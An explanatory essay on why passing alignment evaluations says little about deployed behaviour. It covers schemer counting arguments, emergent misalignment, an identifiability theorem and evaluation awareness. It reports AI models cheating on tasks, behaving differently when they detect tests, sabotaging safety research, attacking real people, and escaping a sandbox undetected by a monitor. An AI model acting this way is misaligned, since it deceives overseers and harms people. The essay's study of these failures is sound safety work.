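One argument that unintended goals are likely is that there are so many of them. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith applies this argument to schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it pursue that goal later, whereas a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, and other things being equal, training seems more likely to produce one. Carlsmith does not trust an exact count, so he argues more loosely that there are enough ways to end up with a schemer that the possibility deserves serious weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems advanced enough to scheme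 and trained by the methods of the time.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that machine learning can't work. For any set of labelled photographs, far more of the functions that match the labels fail on new photographs than succeed. If the reasoning were sound, neural networks would almost never pass a held-out test, but they routinely do.

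This refutes any count that gives every function equal weight, but not a weighted count. Training searches through parameter settings, and some functions are produced by many more settings than others, as the colour rules were in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues. A count of parameter settings would therefore be evidence about what training is likely to produce. But nobody knows how to do this count for the goals of a large language model, so we can infer little about the probability of bad goals from the number that are conceivable.

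Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a network has something like a slot for a goal, which training fills with one of many candidates. The CoinRun results give some support to their view, because the agent's actions and its reward estimates followed different proxies.

### Concepts learned from human text

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, defended the argument in an online exchange in October 2025. He wrote that training does not single out the motivation developers want an AI to learn, because many motivations are possible and the dataset "underspecifies" the intended one. He dismissed the common replies that training gives the AI a reason to acquire the right motivation and that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not arrive at a solution at random.

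A critic in the same exchange answered that optimists about current language models think developers have successfully pointed the models towards following instructions, not that every mind naturally obeys. On this view, the concept of following instructions was already present in the text the models learned from, and the result generalizes well enough to be useful. The critic compared this to Newton's law of gravity, which is not exactly right but was good enough for landing on the moon. One weakness of the comparison is that no equally simple rival to Newton's law fitted the planets' past movements but predicted that they would fly off into space, whereas in CoinRun an equally simple rival to the intended goal fitted the training data perfectly.

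The point about concepts is stronger. Koch and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who pursue food, friendship and love rather than as many descendants as possible. Carlsmith has pointed out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive, whereas a language model acquires many human concepts before developers begin to shape its behaviour.

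However, the text also supplies concepts for unintended goals. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that learns to get people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code, instead of writing the code they need. As long as writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, the two goals produce the same behaviour. A model familiar with human concepts can learn the intended goal more easily, but that doesn't show that training will select this goal over a similar one, such as getting approval.

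### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on fine-tuned language models show how strong such preferences can be. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

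A model could fit the insecure-code data in at least two ways, by writing bad code only or by behaving badly in general. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared two such solutions in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, also from 2025, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced models that behaved badly on other subjects too. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution fitted the data better for a given amount of change to the model's parameters, and random disturbances to those parameters harmed it less.

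So ordinary fine-tuning clearly favoured the broader solution over the narrower one. This is evidence against treating every goal that fits the data as equally likely. It could even encourage developers, since a general disposition to be helpful may be just as easy to learn from examples of good behaviour. But the training examples here were harmful, so these are not cases of goal misgeneralization. The experiments also compared a broad solution with a narrow one, rather than an intended goal with an equally broad rival that earns the same approval in training.

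## What a passed evaluation shows about a deployed model

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot check references and can only watch how applicants behave in a trial. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and Schemers, who want the money and power for their own purposes. A capable applicant of any of the three kinds can pass a trial that a child designs.

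Cotra's trial represents training, but the same difficulty affects the tests that developers run on a finished model. People often infer from good behavior in those tests that the model will behave well in deployment.

A trial gives the child some information about the applicants. In an invented example, 60 of 100 applicants are incompetent, 20 are Saints and 20 are Sycophants or Schemers. If only the incompetent fail, passing raises the chance that an applicant is a Saint from 20% to 50%. But the odds between Saints and the other competent applicants stay at one to one, however long the trial lasts. For AI models, those odds depend on which motives training tends to produce, and Cotra reports that optimists and pessimists disagree about this.

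### The identifiability theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem mathematically. An evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure, such as a benchmark, in which the evaluator observes a finite set H_E of interaction histories (sequences of inputs and responses). A hypothesis θ specifies how the model behaves after every possible history, including untested ones. The model may also receive a signal z that correlates with testing, such as the typical format of a benchmark question, so each hypothesis assigns a probability to every action, given the history and z.

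Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results D the same probability:

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

The hypotheses equivalent to the true one form its indistinguishability set. Its members match in everything the evaluator records, whereas members of the similar near-optimal set F* need only have the same average score.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only on H_E, that the possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on z, and that two of the hypotheses agree throughout H_E but differ somewhere outside it. It follows that no test using only behaviour under E can show which of those two is true of the model. This is because the evaluator chooses inputs in the same way in both cases and both hypotheses give the same probabilities for the responses, so the results have the same distribution,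 however many questions the evaluator asks from the same regime.

The theorem assumes most of its conclusion by assuming that two such hypotheses exist. It does not show that the worse one is at all likely, and Santos-Grueiro denies that it makes testing useless or implies that well-behaved models are deceptive. Tests on a small language model showed that one model can comply when its input contains an explicit sign of evaluation and behave differently without that sign.

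Tests can still provide strong evidence about the kinds of situations they sample. If 1,000 cases drawn at random from a distribution produce no failures, the failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound may not hold if the cases in deployment come from a different distribution.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between the two. Let R be the regime, either evaluation or deployment with equal probability, and let Z now stand for everything the model can observe. Since a model can respond only to what it observes, its actions cannot reveal more about the regime than Z does. If V is the largest difference between evaluation and deployment in the probability of any kind of action, then

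$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

where I(Z;R) is the information, in units called nats, that the observations carry about the regime. If they carry none, behaviour must be the same in both. At 0.005 nats, the probability of an action can differ by at most ten percentage points, which is still a lot if the action is catastrophic. A model that can always recognise a test has about 0.69 nats, and the bound then exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. Evaluators can therefore learn more from a pass if they make the test closely resemble real use.

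### Equal on one test, different on another

Current language models score alike on some behaviours and very differently on others. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 simulated scenarios covering 37 behaviours, often with a user who applied pressure over several turns. Another model graded the responses from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its grades correlated at 0.84 with human raters' grades.

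The models scored similarly on harmful content, averaging 4.65, but their scores for protecting privacy ranged from 1.22 to 5.00. A company that compared them only on harmful content would learn almost nothing about how they handle private information.

These gaps are not underspecification in the strict sense, because the models came from nine developers with different pipelines, and some developers may have put more work into privacy. The comparison also gives some support to relying on tests, because models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variance in scores. A model's overall score is therefore some guide to its untested behaviour, much as ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy under distribution shift when models differ widely in quality. It should be a poorer guide among the best models, whose overall scores are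 close together. Petrova and Burden warn that the factor may not be stable, since they had fewer models than behaviours.

A further gap separates a model from the product that contains it. Developers place a model inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

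$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where M is the model's weights, S the scaffold, and C the context, including the users, the tasks and the oversight. Testing M does not determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

The Oxford researchers tested whether the scaffold matters by collecting 180 transcripts from three models in four scaffolds. One was a plain chatbot, and another instructed the model to help users check its answers. Coders who did not know which scaffold was in use rated this help from 0 to 2. The checking scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 0.33 in all four. Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

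The study had only about 15 transcripts for each combination, so it could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, and it measured helpfulness rather than dangerous behaviour. But the difference for Claude is large, so developers who swap one model for another cannot assume that the old scaffold will still work.

### Accidental divergence and evaluation awareness

The image classifiers in the Google experiments could not recognise a test. Their scores on pixelated photographs diverged by accident, and would have diverged whether the photographs came from a researcher or a customer. A model with evaluation awareness, by contrast, changes its behaviour in response to signs that somebody is testing it.

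Santos-Grueiro illustrates the difference with simulated agents that must cross a grid without falling into lava. The safe path always has guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent needs the guardrails to find its way, so it falls in by accident when they are missing. Another can cross safely without them, but uses their absence as a cue to take a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 simulated runs in each setting, this second agent failed 0.008% of the time in tests, about the same as an agent that was always careful. In deployment it failed 48% of the time, compared with 0.024% for the careful agent. Santos-Grueiro specified how each agent would behave, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often training produces it.

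Wider testing can uncover accidental divergence. It won't uncover evaluation awareness if the new tests contain the same telltale signs as the old ones.

Many writers, including O'Brien in *Evaluation Awareness*, use the term only for a model's recognition that it is being tested, and recent models often suspect that they are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

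A model whose output mentions that it might be in a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. To find out whether signs of testing affect its behavior, researchers have to change those signs while keeping the task the same.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested whether telling models they were being evaluated changed how often they cheated on a task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment measured a change in behaviour, unlike tests that only measure how often a model recognises an evaluation. However, peralice calls the work tentative, it covers a single task, and Fable 5.2 might have treated the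 added line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome.

In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers read the model's internal activity as linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

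A model may behave worse in a test if it believes that nobody real can get hurt, and the test could then overstate the danger in ordinary use. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. However, the model also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

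A good result is harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's documentation, which Ivanov quotes.

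### Is this only the problem of induction?

No finite set of observations can prove what will happen next. A bridge that has carried a thousand lorries might collapse under the next one, but people still consider load tests useful. Why should they trust a language model's evaluation any less?

This is a fair criticism of the theorem. We can also imagine a bridge that passes every load test and then fails, so a rival hypothesis is not alarming merely because it exists. Engineers trust load tests because physics and experience indicate that bridges that perform alike in tests will perform alike in use.

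The Google experiments tested the corresponding assumption for machine-learning models and found that it fails for some behaviours, such as recognising pixelated photographs. They provide evidence, as the theorem cannot, that ordinary training produces models with equal scores but different behaviour, and they measure where the differences are large.

The evidence that ordinary training produces evaluation awareness is weaker. Santos-Grueiro takes the small language model as a sign that inductive bias does not reliably rule out such behaviour. But that model shows only that the behaviour is possible, and something a researcher can produce on purpose may still be rare in practice. The Fable 5.2 result is more relevant because it concerns a model trained for general use.

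### Does the seed matter if developers test the weights they deploy?

A hospital that tests a network and then installs it does not need to know how networks trained with other random seeds would have performed. D'Amour and colleagues make the related point that stress-test results apply to individual checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. If a checkpoint does well on images from the hospital's new camera, poor results from networks trained with other seeds do not count against it.

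Seed variation still matters for untested behaviour. If models trained from different seeds behave very differently on images from a new camera, developers need to test the model they plan to install on that camera's images.

Retraining from scratch produces another model from the near-optimal set, and the old stress-test results do not carry over to it. Reusing the seed does not help if anything in the pipeline has changed. An update that starts from the tested weights may preserve more of the old behaviour, but the insecure-code experiment showed that even narrow fine-tuning can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

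Results also differ between models from the same developer. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to have this problem. Outside evaluators also do not always receive the final weights. Apollo Research had early checkpoints of Opus 4.6, and UK AISI had a pre-release Mythos 5.2, so their findings apply to the released models only if later changes did not affect the relevant behaviour.

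### What narrows the possibilities

D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers test every required behaviour that the held-out test does not guarantee. These tests have to match the intended use, because performance on one stress test only weakly predicts performance on another. For example, a hospital learns more by testing a model on images from its own camera than by using a general robustness benchmark.

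The same applies to AI agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. They also tested whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment. Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that good behaviour in a simulation is stronger evidence about deployment if the model cannot tell the simulation from real use.

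D'Amour and colleagues also recommend constraining training so that models rely on suitable features for each application. Their results suggest that this need not reduce the ordinary test score. If a model with a near-optimal score already behaves as required, the constraint only has to select it.

Developers can only write constraints for problems they have thought of, though. Cotra points out that if a capable model is a Sycophant, correcting its bad behaviour might turn it into a Saint or might just teach it to hide that behaviour. Developers who train a model to pass a particular test therefore need a separate test to find out what it learned.

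Evaluators can use a model's internal activity to distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same behaviour. Santos-Grueiro proposes that they record this activity along with the model's actions, since two models that act alike may compute their answers differently. For example, only one of them might use signs that it is being tested when choosing what to do. Like behavioural evidence, internal evidence comes from a limited number of tests, and researchers may misread it. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that present tools can provide guarantees.

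Observing a model in deployment avoids the gap between test and use, but it may reveal a failure only after the damage is done. That delay is tolerable when a doctor can correct a wrong label, but much less so when the harm is irreversible. Observation also depends on monitors that notice the failure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's post, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

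In one experiment, UK AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

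Each kind of evidence has gaps, so developers can combine several kinds. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, an analysis of the training process and an alignment assessment. The theorem concerns hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and for this Anthropic instead argues that the expected harm is low. That argument relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage, and Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.
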